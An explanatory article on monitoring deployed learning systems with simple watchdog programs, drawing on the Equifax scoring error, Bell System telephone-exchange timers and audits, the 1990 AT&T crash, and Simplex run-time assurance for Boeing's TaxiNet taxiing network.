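# Monitoring deployed learning systems with simpler watchdog programs

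## What a watchdog program does and what it measures

A watchdog program is a small program that observes a larger running system and raises an alarm or intervenes when a measurement leaves its expected range. For ordinary software, it mostly checks whether the system is up, how quickly it responds and how many requests end in an error. These checks also matter for a learning system, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data instead of hand-written rules, but such a system can pass all of them and still give wrong answers.

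Equifax, one of the three large American credit reporting agencies, had a failure of this sort in 2022. On 17 March, a code change introduced an error into its Online Model Server, which runs models that produce credit scores. According to the page *Equifax Inc and Equifax Information Services LLC* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, "test code" had got into the live server. Equifax fixed the error by 8 April. The company estimated that it had lowered the scores of about 76,000 people in New York, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, puts the number of people with inaccurate scores in the hundreds of thousands. Lenders who asked for a score still received one, and a check on uptime, speed and error messages doesn't test whether the score is correct.

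The fault here was in the code around the models, which is fairly common. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that the model is often only a small part of a learning system, and that the system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse.

### The parts, in order

When engineers deploy a new model, they often write a few monitoring rules based on their own judgement. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, a rule that sends an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. This rule alone is a small, nearly complete watchdog program.

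The signal is the raw record that the watchdog collects, in this case the account type attached to each request. Predictions, response times, memory use and users' clicks can also serve as signals. The watchdog uses the signal to compute a metric, a number it recalculates repeatedly as the system runs. Here the metric is the share of premium accounts in, say, each day's requests. Some metrics are further removed from the raw record, such as the importance of an input, meaning its influence on a model's predictions. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes how, in October 2019, a monitoring service alerted a Google engineer who worked on content recommendation models that one input to a model had lost importance.

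A watchdog rule also needs reference data, the sample or period that counts as normal. The premium-accounts rule does not name any, so "normal" could mean the model's training data, last month's data or yesterday's. Operators can also compare two versions side by side. In a canary release, they first send a small share of traffic to the new version and compare its results with those of the old one.

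The threshold is the value of the metric at which the watchdog raises an alarm. A threshold described as a "ten percent" change can be ambiguous. If premium accounts normally make up 20% of requests, a ten percent change puts the limits at 18% and 22%, while a change of ten percentage points puts them at 10% and 30%. Leest and colleagues report that such rules often exist only in chat threads and personal notes, so the next engineer may be unable to find out which was meant. The choice matters because a tight threshold produces more false alarms (alarms when nothing relevant is wrong), while a loose one lets real faults continue for longer.

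The alarm is a message to a person or another program, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how to respond. Leest and colleagues describe an online shop whose model predicts which customers are about to leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, which sets off the alarm. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have skewed the traffic for a week, in which case the right response is to wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format upstream and corrupted the inputs. The metric looks the same in all three cases, so an engineer has to check other records to tell them apart.

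A watchdog can also respond without waiting for a person. It may block an output, start a retraining run, order a rollback to an earlier version of the model or software, or hand control to a fallback, which is a simpler and better understood system. Naveed and colleagues found that software detects problems and notifies people largely by itself, but people still choose most of the metrics beforehand and look for the causes afterwards. The automatic responses they found were mainly blocking bad output and retraining.

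### Why it is simple, and what simplicity costs

The premium-accounts rule needs only a count, a division and a comparison, so it is cheap to run, which matters when a system answers millions of requests a day. *Drifter* describes a deliberately lightweight program that Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues built at Outbrain, a content recommendation company, to check the inputs of a large recommender while it runs.

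Simplicity also makes the watchdog easier to verify. An engineer can read the whole rule in a minute and test it on invented data, which nobody can do with a model with millions of fitted numbers. A simple rule is also less likely to fail in the same way as the model. If bad training data have taught the model something false, a counter that learned nothing from those data does not share the mistake. But if the counter and the model read the same broken log, both go wrong. A watchdog that is itself a large model is even less independent, and the review by Naveed and colleagues lists using one language model to judge another's output among the most common ways of detecting trouble.

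A simple watchdog, however, measures only what its designers chose to measure. If it tracks an average, it can miss a problem that affects few users. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of requests, and then the error rate jumps to 30% for a group of users who send 2% of the requests. The overall rate rises only to 5.5%, which would not cross most alert thresholds. Whole parts of a system can also go unmonitored. Naveed and colleagues divide a learning system into five layers: data preparation, the model's path from input to output, the steps of an AI agent where there is one, the machines the system runs on, and the application people use. None of the 94 sources they reviewed describes monitoring across all five layers, and only eight cover four.

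### Leaks, abandonment and drift

"Leak" has two meanings here, and they require very different checks. A resource leak is memory, or another resource, that stays marked as in use after the work that needed it has ended. For example, a program might reserve a block of memory for each visitor and fail to release it when the visitor leaves. The metric is the amount in use, and the sign of a leak is a slow rise that does not reverse when traffic falls. A data leak is information reaching a person or system not entitled to it, such as when a support chatbot shows one customer another customer's address. A data leak doesn't use up a resource, so the watchdog has to check the content of a message and the identity of the recipient, which are much harder to reduce to a number. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review by most of the same team (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025),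 counts data leakage among the serious violations that can occur while a learning system runs.

Abandonment also has two meanings. An abandoned task is one that no process is working on but that has not been closed, such as an export job whose process crashed halfway and which the job list still shows as running. User abandonment is a user leaving before finishing what they came to do, such as a shopper who fills a basket and closes the page at the payment form. Neither produces an error message, so a watchdog needs a time limit, after which it treats an inactive task or visit as abandoned. If the limit is too short, the watchdog kills slow but healthy jobs. User abandonment is also ambiguous, because a person who leaves a chatbot after one reply may have given up or may have got exactly what they wanted.

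Data drift is a change over time in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs. For example, a shop's model was trained on data from middle-aged customers and now receives data mostly from students. Concept drift is a change over time in P(Y | X), the relation between the inputs and the correct output. For example, a pattern of small card payments that used to be innocent starts to indicate a new fraud. Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was good, and it never finds out for the loans it refused. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, as when a shop counts returned parcels because it cannot measure satisfaction. Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. At Equifax it was at most 22 days, because the company had fixed the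 error by then.

A watchdog can compute data drift within the hour because it needs only the inputs. Detecting concept drift reliably requires comparing predictions with correct answers, so it takes at least as long as the label delay, unless a proxy moves sooner. Leest and colleagues note that a shift in the inputs may be benign, whereas concept drift usually makes a model perform worse. Concept drift would therefore be the better one to watch for first, but Naveed and colleagues found that data drift was among the most frequently monitored properties, while concept drift appeared in two of 94 sources.

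How much drift matters, and where it comes from, depends on whether the model changes after release. Some models stay fixed until somebody replaces them. Drift then comes from the world or the surrounding software, and the original training data remain a sensible basis for comparison. Developers update other models with fresh data every month, night or hour so that they can keep up with a changing world, but these updates can also introduce faults from the incoming data. When the fresh data are users' reactions to the model's own output, as with a recommender that learns from clicks on the items it displayed, the model's earlier choices affect the data used for its next update.

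A jump in one of the watchdog's metrics may therefore come from the users, the data pipeline or last night's update. The reference data also go out of date, for example when a threshold was chosen for last month's model, which is no longer running. Naveed and colleagues list this among the open problems, because there is no settled way to account for changes in the measurements caused by retraining.

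### The evidence that monitoring works

It is thin, at least in published form. For their 2026 review Naveed and colleagues searched academic databases, preprints and the web, started from 7,186 results and kept 94 sources on the monitoring of learning systems in real use. Of these, 37 are academic publications and 57 are "gray literature", which here means mostly vendors' websites and preprints. Sixteen sources report practitioners' habits and complaints without proposing anything to test. The other 78 present an approach or a tool, and adding up the review's counts by type of source gives this picture:

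| Type of source | No formal evaluation | Offline or controlled evaluation | Evaluation in live production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3 | 13 | 8 | 24 |
| Gray literature | 42 | 11 | 1 | 54 |
| All | 45 | 24 | 9 | 78 |

So the large majority of the 45 unevaluated approaches are vendors' products. Vendors offer other kinds of figures, such as Coralogix's claim that over 4,000 teams use its monitoring software. That is evidence of sales, but not of how many faults the software found, how late it found them, or how many false alarms it raised.

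The academic rows look better, with a third of the approaches tested on a live system, but that is only eight approaches. The selection probably inflates the share, because the reviewers left out methods that no practitioner had developed or used. They also did not grade the quality of the evaluations or check any results themselves. An offline test mostly shows whether a monitor finds known failures in data that do not change. The 45 unevaluated approaches may work, and a company may have good private records of what its watchdogs caught, but outsiders cannot tell. Approaches for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) are the hardest for outsiders to judge, because 46 of the 50 sources that cover it are gray literature.

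Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, went to the practitioners instead. Their report, numbered AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team also read 87 papers, and sorted excerpts from the papers and remarks from the workshops into six categories of monitoring:

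- Functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operational: whether it gives consistent service across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: whether it is transparent to people and of high quality.
- Security: whether it is secure against attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and directives.
- Large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects promote human flourishing.

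Drift belongs under functionality. Resource leaks and abandoned tasks are operational. User abandonment fits best under human factors, and data leaks fit mostly under security. The NIST team admits that the categories overlap.

The participants' comments show where people who run these systems get stuck, though as opinions they cannot show how often monitors fail. One difficulty is detecting drift. Participants wanted to know how to tell that a model has become stale, and one asked what happens to drift monitoring when the loop between monitoring and intervention gets tighter, as it does in any system that keeps learning. Rao and colleagues class drift detection as a "barrier", meaning a known obstacle. They list the more basic problem of how to establish the baseline and thresholds among the "gaps", which are matters that have had too little attention. Asking users directly is of limited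 help because, as one participant remarked, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

Logging is another barrier. A system spread over many machines writes its records in many places, and messages between the machines take time, so no log shows the state of the whole system at a single moment. An abandoned task can be missed because the sending machine has recorded it as sent, while the machine that should have picked it up has recorded nothing.

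## Telephone exchanges that checked themselves for lost memory and abandoned calls

Telephone engineers were already dealing with lost memory and abandoned work in the 1960s. In 1965 the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most of the American telephone network, opened its first commercial No. 1 ESS (Electronic Switching System) exchange. One central processor running a stored program controlled every call the exchange handled, so a single fault could cut off a whole district. By 1978 more than 1,000 of these exchanges served over 15 million subscribers, according to *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978).

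An exchange does not learn, so it is much easier to check than a learning system. Its designers can write down what a correct state looks like. For example, every call record marked busy must belong to a call in progress. A small program can test this rule exactly, without reference data or an estimate of what is normal. Designers can also write many such rules for the memory and job queues of the machines that run a learning system, but not for the model's predictions.

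Toy gives the design goals as no more than a few minutes out of service per year and at most 0.01 percent of calls processed incorrectly. *No. 1 ESS Maintenance Plan* (Downing, Nowak and Tuomenoksa, 1964), which Toy cites for these goals, allows 0.02 percent and limits downtime to two hours over a working life of 40 years, or three minutes a year. A technician could hardly reach the building in three minutes, so the exchange had to find most faults and work around them by itself.

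### The timer and the maze

The Bell engineers' main protection against broken hardware was a second processor. In No. 1 ESS, both processors carried out the same instructions in step, and special circuits compared selected values inside them every 5.5-microsecond machine cycle. If the values differed, something had gone wrong in one processor, and a test program then identified which one. But the comparison could not detect a mistake in the program, because both processors ran the same program on the same data and so produced the same wrong values.

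A timer covered part of this gap. Engineers now call such a device a watchdog timer, a counter that triggers an action unless the main program resets it before it reaches a limit. Downing and colleagues write that in No. 1 ESS, a clock sent the counter a signal every 10 milliseconds, and the counter ran for up to 640 milliseconds. Normal call processing had to send an "enable" signal at about the halfway point and then a "reset" signal, which restarted the count. If either signal failed to arrive, the counter ran out and started an emergency circuit.

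Using two signals was a sensible precaution because a faulty program could get stuck in a short loop that happened to contain the reset instruction. A timer with one signal would then never run out, but a timer that also needed the enable signal at the right moment probably would. The engineers also tied the signals to real work. The program kept its own count of time and recorded whether it had recently finished the jobs at each of five priority levels. If jobs at some level were not getting done, the exchange first accepted new calls more slowly, in case it was only overloaded. If that did not help, it reset vital data in memory.

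The emergency circuit had to work even when the processor did not, so it generated its own timing pulses and needed no program to direct it. It proceeded roughly as follows:

1. It interrupted the processor and started a test program, at first without changing any equipment.
2. The test program ran a series of tests arranged as a maze, with only one correct path. A processor that got a test wrong strayed from the path.
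3. A second timer, with a limit of 0.704 milliseconds, ran during the maze. The program reset it repeatedly as long as it stayed on course.
4. If this timer ran out, the circuit connected a different combination of processor, program memory and the wiring between them, and the maze began again.
5. Once a combination got through the maze, the engineers' term for it was "sane", and a recovery program took over to restore call processing.

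The maze checked only whether this combination could follow instructions, which a simple test can do very quickly. Finding the faulty circuit was a much larger task, and it could wait until calls were going through again.

The smaller No. 2 ESS, for suburban offices, had a simpler arrangement. Toy explains that each processor had its own timer, and the working processor cleared both at set intervals. If a timer ran out, the standby processor took over automatically and ran a restart program, which had only two possible configurations to try. In both designs, the replacement ran the same program as the original rather than acting as a simpler controller.

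A timer can detect a program that has stopped or strayed from its normal sequence, but not one that runs on time and does the wrong thing. In *No. 4 ESS*, published in the Bell System Technical Journal, the Bell engineers Meyers, Routt and Yoder (1977) describe this problem in a much larger exchange, which handled long-distance traffic at up to 500,000 call attempts an hour. The processor could keep cycling through its work while no calls were completed, so the maintenance software included a program that placed test calls and followed their progress. A check of this kind is closer than a timer to what Equifax needed in 2022.

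### Audits: finding records that no call is using

The exchange kept a record in memory, the call register, for each call it was setting up. When a call no longer needed its register, the program returned the register to a list of idle ones. Each idle register held the address of the next one on the list.

A small programming error can break such a list. Meyers and colleagues give the example of a programmer who calculates an address as 2 × (base + index) instead of base + 2 × index. With a base of 1,000 and an index of 5, the program should write to address 1,010 but instead writes to 2,010, replacing whatever was stored there. If that was a link in the middle of the idle list, every register beyond it becomes unreachable. Those registers are empty and undamaged, but the exchange can no longer use them, so it can handle fewer calls at once.

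A register can also get lost in the opposite way, when a call ends but the program fails to mark its register as idle. This resource leak leaves the register looking exactly like one in use. If the program handling the call stopped halfway, the leaked register is also evidence of an abandoned task.

No. 4 ESS dealt with damaged records through audits, small programs that ran alongside call processing and checked one kind of data each. Meyers and colleagues list three techniques:

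- Direct comparison, in which the audit compares data with a second copy, in memory or on disk.
- Comparison by association, in which it verifies that records which should point to each other do so.
- Format comparison, in which it checks whether the contents of a record look reasonable.

Association is the technique that suits a lost call register. An audit can note every register used by the calls in progress, then check all the registers. If a register is marked busy but no call in progress uses it, it has leaked, and the audit returns it to the idle list. The audit must avoid freeing a register that the program has just reserved but may not have linked to its call yet, because that would make a real call fail.

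The designers of No. 4 ESS set how often each audit ran according to how badly errors in the data it checked would affect the exchange. They also interleaved the audits so that a long one did not delay a shorter, more urgent one. Other programs that detected something odd could request an audit immediately.

An invented example shows why this was worth the effort. An exchange has 10,000 call registers, handles 200,000 calls a day, and loses one register for every 10,000 calls, or 20 a day. After 25 days it has lost 500 registers, or 5 percent, but callers notice nothing because the exchange rarely needs them all at once. If the busiest hour needs 9,000, calls start failing for lack of a register on about day 50, long after the fault began and with no obvious connection to it.

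One in 10,000 is 0.01 percent, the share of calls that Toy says the exchange was allowed to mishandle. So even if every lost register came with a spoiled call, the exchange would meet its accuracy target while it slowly ran out of memory. The error rate cannot reveal this problem, because the rate stays the same from day to day and the harm comes from the losses adding up.

Now suppose an audit runs every hour. On average the exchange loses less than one register between audits, and the detection delay falls from weeks to at most an hour. But the programming error is still there, and the audit hides it from callers. If a software update makes the leak ten times worse, to 200 registers a day, the audit recovers about eight an hour and service still seems perfect, so the only sign of trouble is the number of repairs.

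This is why it helps to count them. *DEFINITY Enterprise Communications Server Release 5 Maintenance and Test for R5vs/si* (1997) is a manual for a later switch from Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T had spun off. It describes a screen that shows how many times each audit corrected an error, found an error it could not correct, or aborted. A rise in corrected errors suggests a new leak that the audit is still containing. Errors that the audit could not correct need a person's attention. An audit that aborted may have left part of the data unchecked, so a low error count does not show that the data is sound.

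The screen lists only audits with something to report, so an empty list could mean that the data are clean or that no audit has run. An operator can confirm that audits are running by checking the count of complete audit cycles, which the DEFINITY manual describes.

A switch can't detect some errors by checking only its own records. When two switches handle the two ends of a call, one may have recorded it as finished while the other still holds it open, which technicians call a hung call. Avaya's *Call State Audit Test (#257)*, from the documentation of a successor system, describes an audit that queries the switch at the far end about the state of the call. The other switch has up to two minutes to reply. If the two records differ, the audit tears the call down. This simple rule frees the line but doesn't establish which record was right. A "pass" on this test means only that the query went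 out correctly, not that the call is fine.

### Heartbeats, leases and the slope of memory use

Programmers still use all of these checks, mostly under other names. A heartbeat is a watchdog timer that works over a network. The program sends a signal at regular intervals to a monitor, which restarts the program or raises an alarm when the signals stop. Like a timer with a badly placed reset, a heartbeat can miss a failure. Programmers often put it in a separate thread, which runs independently of the main work and can keep sending signals for days after that work has frozen. They can avoid this by having the program send the heartbeat only after it finishes a piece of real work, which is essentially what the Bell engineers did with their list of completed jobs.

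A lease deals with abandoned tasks. A worker program that takes a job from a queue holds it for a fixed time, say five minutes, and must renew its claim before then to keep it. If the worker crashes, the lease expires and another worker can take the job. No. 1 ESS had a version of this. Programs that tested faulty equipment shared an area of memory called the maintenance control register, and Downing and colleagues report that a control program limited each hold to 10 minutes. Such time limits are hard to choose. If the limit is too short, a slow worker can lose its job to a second one and both may do it, which is harmless when the job produces a report but can be harmful when it makes a payment. A useful metric is the age of the oldest job that no worker has finished or renewed, because an average over all jobs would hide a few that have been stuck for a week.

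The exact way to find lost memory is still to audit it against a list of the records that should exist. Cisco's alarm list for its telephone switching software includes one alarm for "Recovered Memory of Stale Call" and another for lost call data records. But most programs have no list of what should be in memory, so operators monitor total memory use instead. The same Cisco list has alarms for minor, major and critical levels of memory use. Alarms set at fixed levels are simple but tend to go off late, because a slow leak has to use up most of the spare memory before it reaches the first level.

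The slope gives earlier warning. Memory use rises and falls with traffic, so the operator compares readings taken under similar conditions, such as the lowest value of each night. Suppose a server has 16 gigabytes and its nightly low was 6.0 gigabytes on Monday, 6.2 on Tuesday and 6.4 on Wednesday. It is losing 0.2 gigabytes a day, so the remaining 9.6 will last at most 48 days, and less in practice because daytime traffic needs memory too. Three nights are too few to be sure, and some programs legitimately use more memory after a restart, for example to fill a cache (a store of recent results kept for quick reuse). A cache eventually stops growing, so the operator has to wait long enough to see whether memory use levels off or keeps rising because of a leak. Many teams skip the diagnosis and restart the program every night, which works but also removes the evidence of a leak.

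These checks work on a learning system with little change, because a model server can leak memory and a retraining job can stop partway through, like any other program.

### When the response causes the damage

All of these watchdogs act on what they find, and acting has a downside. In No. 4 ESS, if an audit could not repair the damage, a control program could order a restart at one of several levels of severity. As Meyers and colleagues describe them, phase 1 reset limited areas of temporary memory and kept all calls. Phase 2 reset all temporary memory and kept only stable calls. Phase 3 did the same, and also rebuilt the hardware configuration and checked permanent memory. Phase 4 disconnected everyone, and only a person could start it. A restart took between one second and a little over a minute. Three unnecessary one-minute restarts would have used up the exchange's downtime allowance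 of three minutes a year.

Field experience suggested that recovery was indeed the weak point. Toy divides the downtime that came from the processor into four causes:

| Cause | Share of downtime | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery deficiencies | 35% | Faults that the system failed to detect, or failed to isolate and work around |
| Procedural errors | 30% | Mistakes by staff, and wrong or inadequate manuals |
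| Hardware | 20% | Failures in both copies of a duplicated unit at once |
| Software | 15% | Errors that damage memory, and endless loops that only a major restart can clear |

One of Toy's examples of a procedural error is a technician who sets out to repair the standby processor but pulls a circuit board out of the working one. The technician, too, is responding to an alarm. The first two rows make up 65 percent of the downtime, though not all of it came from responses that went wrong, because Toy's recovery category combines faults that nobody noticed with faults that the system noticed and handled badly, without separating the two. The figures show that, once duplication had dealt with most broken parts, much of the remaining downtime came from the machinery and procedures meant to deal with faults. They do not show that the exchange would have been better off without automatic recovery,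 because the table counts only the failures that got through. A broken component that the exchange replaced in a few milliseconds adds almost nothing to the hardware row.

The Bell engineers knew that this machinery could fail unnoticed, because it was idle most of the time. In No. 4 ESS, up to a quarter of the hardware circuitry served only for maintenance, and normal traffic would never reveal a fault in it. So they tested it routinely. In No. 1 ESS, test programs introduced differences between the two processors to see whether the system responded, and periodically changed the memory configuration to make sure that it could still be changed. Testing too often was also a problem, because a unit could not serve as a backup while it was being tested.

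None of this prevented the failure of AT&T's long-distance network on 15 January 1990. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's technical account. At about 2:30 p.m., a No. 4 ESS exchange in New York had a minor hardware problem and started its normal recovery routine, which took four to six seconds. It signalled connected exchanges to hold back new calls, and they recorded that it was out of service. A few seconds later, the New York exchange recovered and began sending out calls. The first of these prompted each connected exchange to record that New York was back in service.

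A software flaw left the processor that handled this update vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged some of its data. As designed, the exchange then took the processor out of service to restart it, and the duplicate took over. But the duplicate had the same flaw, and a second pair of closely spaced calls put it out of action as well. This cut the exchange off from the signalling network, which exchanges use to coordinate calls, and the same failures spread to other exchanges.

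*Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reports, from an interview in the trade magazine *Telephony*, that the flaw had arrived in a mid-December update that AT&T loaded into all 114 of its No. 4 ESS exchanges. It had no effect for about a month, until a particular sequence of events triggered it. Engineers realised early that something was wrong, but their standard procedures did not help, and they did not clear the last link until 11:30 that night. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a later account of the collapse, reports that over 50 million calls were blocked and traces the flaw to one misplaced instruction in the recovery software.

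Detection mostly worked. The New York exchange detected its hardware problem, and the other exchanges detected their damaged data. The trouble came from how they responded. Restarting was reasonable for a single exchange, but each restart produced messages that could bring down its neighbours. The duplicates gave no protection because they ran identical software. AT&T eventually stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on its backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the affected processors. The next day it rolled the exchanges back to the previous program.

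A canary release lasting a few days might well have missed the flaw, given that the whole network ran for a month without trouble. It would probably have limited the damage, though, because exchanges still running the old program would not have failed in this way. Operators can also limit how many machines may restart at once, or require a pause between restarts, so that a mistaken response stays local. In 1991, after further failures at two regional telephone companies, the federal regulator was preparing to ask for safeguards of this general kind to keep a failure in one part of the network from spreading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*.

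The same caution applies to automatic retraining in a learning system. If a broken data feed sets off a drift alarm that starts retraining, the system will train on the broken data and replace a working model. An operator who automates this response therefore needs to test it as thoroughly as the alarm, and should keep the previous model ready to restore.

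## A learned aircraft taxiing system with a simple fallback

Identical backups, like those in AT&T's exchanges, are also a concern in nuclear plants. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering work, the established defence there is to build the copies differently. For a learning system, engineers can go further by making the backup simple enough to verify and having it take over before the network causes an accident.

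TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft on the ground, suits this arrangement well because the accident to prevent, rolling off the side of the runway, is easy to define and measure.

### What the network does and where it fails

Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway's centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A hand-written controller turns these numbers into a steering angle.

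The controller is easy to check. In the version that *SAVER* (2024) analyses, the steering angle is −0.74 times the cross-track error in metres, minus 0.44 times the heading error in degrees. If an aircraft is 5 metres off the line and its nose is turned 10 degrees away from it, the controller steers about 8 degrees back towards the line (−3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1). The network is much harder to check. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one for this kind of task with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

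Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator with random times of day, clouds and rain (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). Each run lasted 30 seconds and began up to 8 metres from the line, with the aircraft pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. To pass, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. It passed 55.2% of over 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The team then repeated failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, so the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

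Some of the causes were easy to find. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and on clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow caused errors. About 1,450 metres along the runway, where a second runway crossed it and interrupted its markings, the aircraft veered off the runway. Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on a wider range of simulated images. The better of two new versions passed 83% of runs and left the runway in only 0.6%, but it still handled the crossing badly.

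The starting positions were harsh, so these failure rates do not apply to ordinary taxiing. Retraining removed the failures that the team had found and understood, apart from the crossing, but nobody can be sure what others remain, which is a reason to run a separate check while the aircraft is moving.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

The general design, called the Simplex architecture, comes from the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described it in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

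Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but want to use a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter anything. A small checker then checks in one pass whether the list is in order, and a timer limits the wait. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The user always gets a correct list, though sometimes after a longer wait.

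A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. The design has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that switches between them. It also needs a recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller could keep the system within its safety limits. The decision module accepts a command, even a bad one, if the resulting state would still be in this region, and otherwise hands control to the simple controller.

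The recoverable region is smaller than the safe region. An aircraft half a metre from the runway's edge and rolling quickly towards it is still on the runway, but the brakes can no longer keep it there.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for it, and its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the complex controller is in use, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions in which the older laws can keep it stable. Sha adds that the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switch, and that the simple controller must be able to run in time.

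Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. They use checks during operation to supplement or replace pre-release proof that a component is safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to two systems with learned components. It points out that someone has to design a switching rule for each machine, because machines differ in which situations they can recover from.

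### Working out when to stop

For a taxiing aircraft the simple controller can be little more than the brakes. Suppose that it rolls at 10 m/s, that half a second passes before the brakes act, and that they then slow it by 2 m/s every second. The distance it needs is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 5 + 25 = 30 metres.

If the aircraft's heading is 3 degrees off, it moves 30 × sin 3°, or about 1.6 metres, sideways over the 30 metres it needs to stop. The monitor therefore has to trip before the side margin (the gap between the outermost wheel and the edge of the runway) falls below 1.6 metres. With 2 metres left the aircraft can stop in time, but with only 1 metre it will run off the edge even if the brakes work perfectly.

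The same calculation gives quite different limits in other conditions. The last two rows use 25 knots, the taxiing speed in a hazard analysis from *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024). That analysis also assumes a wet runway at dusk. The braking figures are illustrative.

| Speed | Braking | Distance to stop | Sideways movement at 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 8.8 m | 0.5 m |
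| 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 30 m | 1.6 m |
| 12.9 m/s (25 knots) | 2 m/s² | 48 m | 2.5 m |
| 12.9 m/s (25 knots) | 1 m/s² | 89 m | 4.7 m |

A fixed threshold of 1.6 metres would be far too small in the last case. The monitor needs the aircraft's speed and a cautious assumption about its brakes.

The calculation also assumes that the heading stays at 3 degrees while the aircraft stops. The aircraft could move up to 5.2 metres sideways in the same 30 metres if the network kept control of the steering and turned it to 10 degrees. The fallback should therefore also take over the steering, and the calculation has to allow for the sharpest turn possible before it does. Each extra half second of delay at 10 m/s adds 5 metres to the stopping distance. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, argue that existing methods for designing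 backup controllers ignore the deadline for correcting an unsafe course.

### The monitors around the taxiing network

Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, led a team that built such a system around Boeing's taxiing software. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings from a satellite receiver to estimate the cross-track error. This is the preferred estimate.
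- The computer vision monitor finds the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best estimate that GPS or vision has supplied. It serves when neither of them is available.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the network's current input resembles its training data. The system uses this to help decide when to end a temporary intervention.

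A selector picks the position monitor with the highest confidence, and a second program, the contingency manager, issues one of three commands: NORMAL leaves the network in control, SLOW reduces the speed, and HALT stops the aircraft. The contingency manager chooses based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked now, which is essentially the calculation above. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that each program meets its specification.

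SLOW is a useful middle step. Slowing from 10 to 5 m/s cuts the sideways movement in the example from 1.6 to 0.5 metres, which gives an aircraft close to the limit more room. Cofer includes SLOW because the network may improve its estimate in the meantime, or the monitors may become more certain, and then the aircraft need not stop on the runway.

For the tests, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases, but his presentation doesn't give the number of runs or unnecessary stops. The two staged failures show that the mechanism can work. Measuring how often it would miss a real departure or stop the aircraft unnecessarily would require a test like the 4,000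 simulator runs, with the monitors switched on.

### Why the check survives retraining

None of the numbers in the braking calculation comes from the network, so retraining doesn't change the runway's edge, the aircraft's speed or the strength of its brakes. There are also no reference data to go out of date, because the threshold comes from geometry and physics instead of a sample of past behaviour. If the new network is worse, the monitor trips more often, but the aircraft should still stop on the runway. This holds only if the calculation allows for any turn the aircraft can make. If the engineers allowed only for the turns the old network made, the check still depends on that network and may not hold for the new one.

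The confidence monitor lacks this advantage because it compares inputs with the training data and so needs an update whenever those data change. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, proposes monitors that estimate from a network's inputs whether it is performing well, and suggests recalibrating them at set intervals if the system goes on learning. In Cofer's design, an outdated confidence monitor could return control to the network too soon, but the position monitors could still stop the aircraft again.

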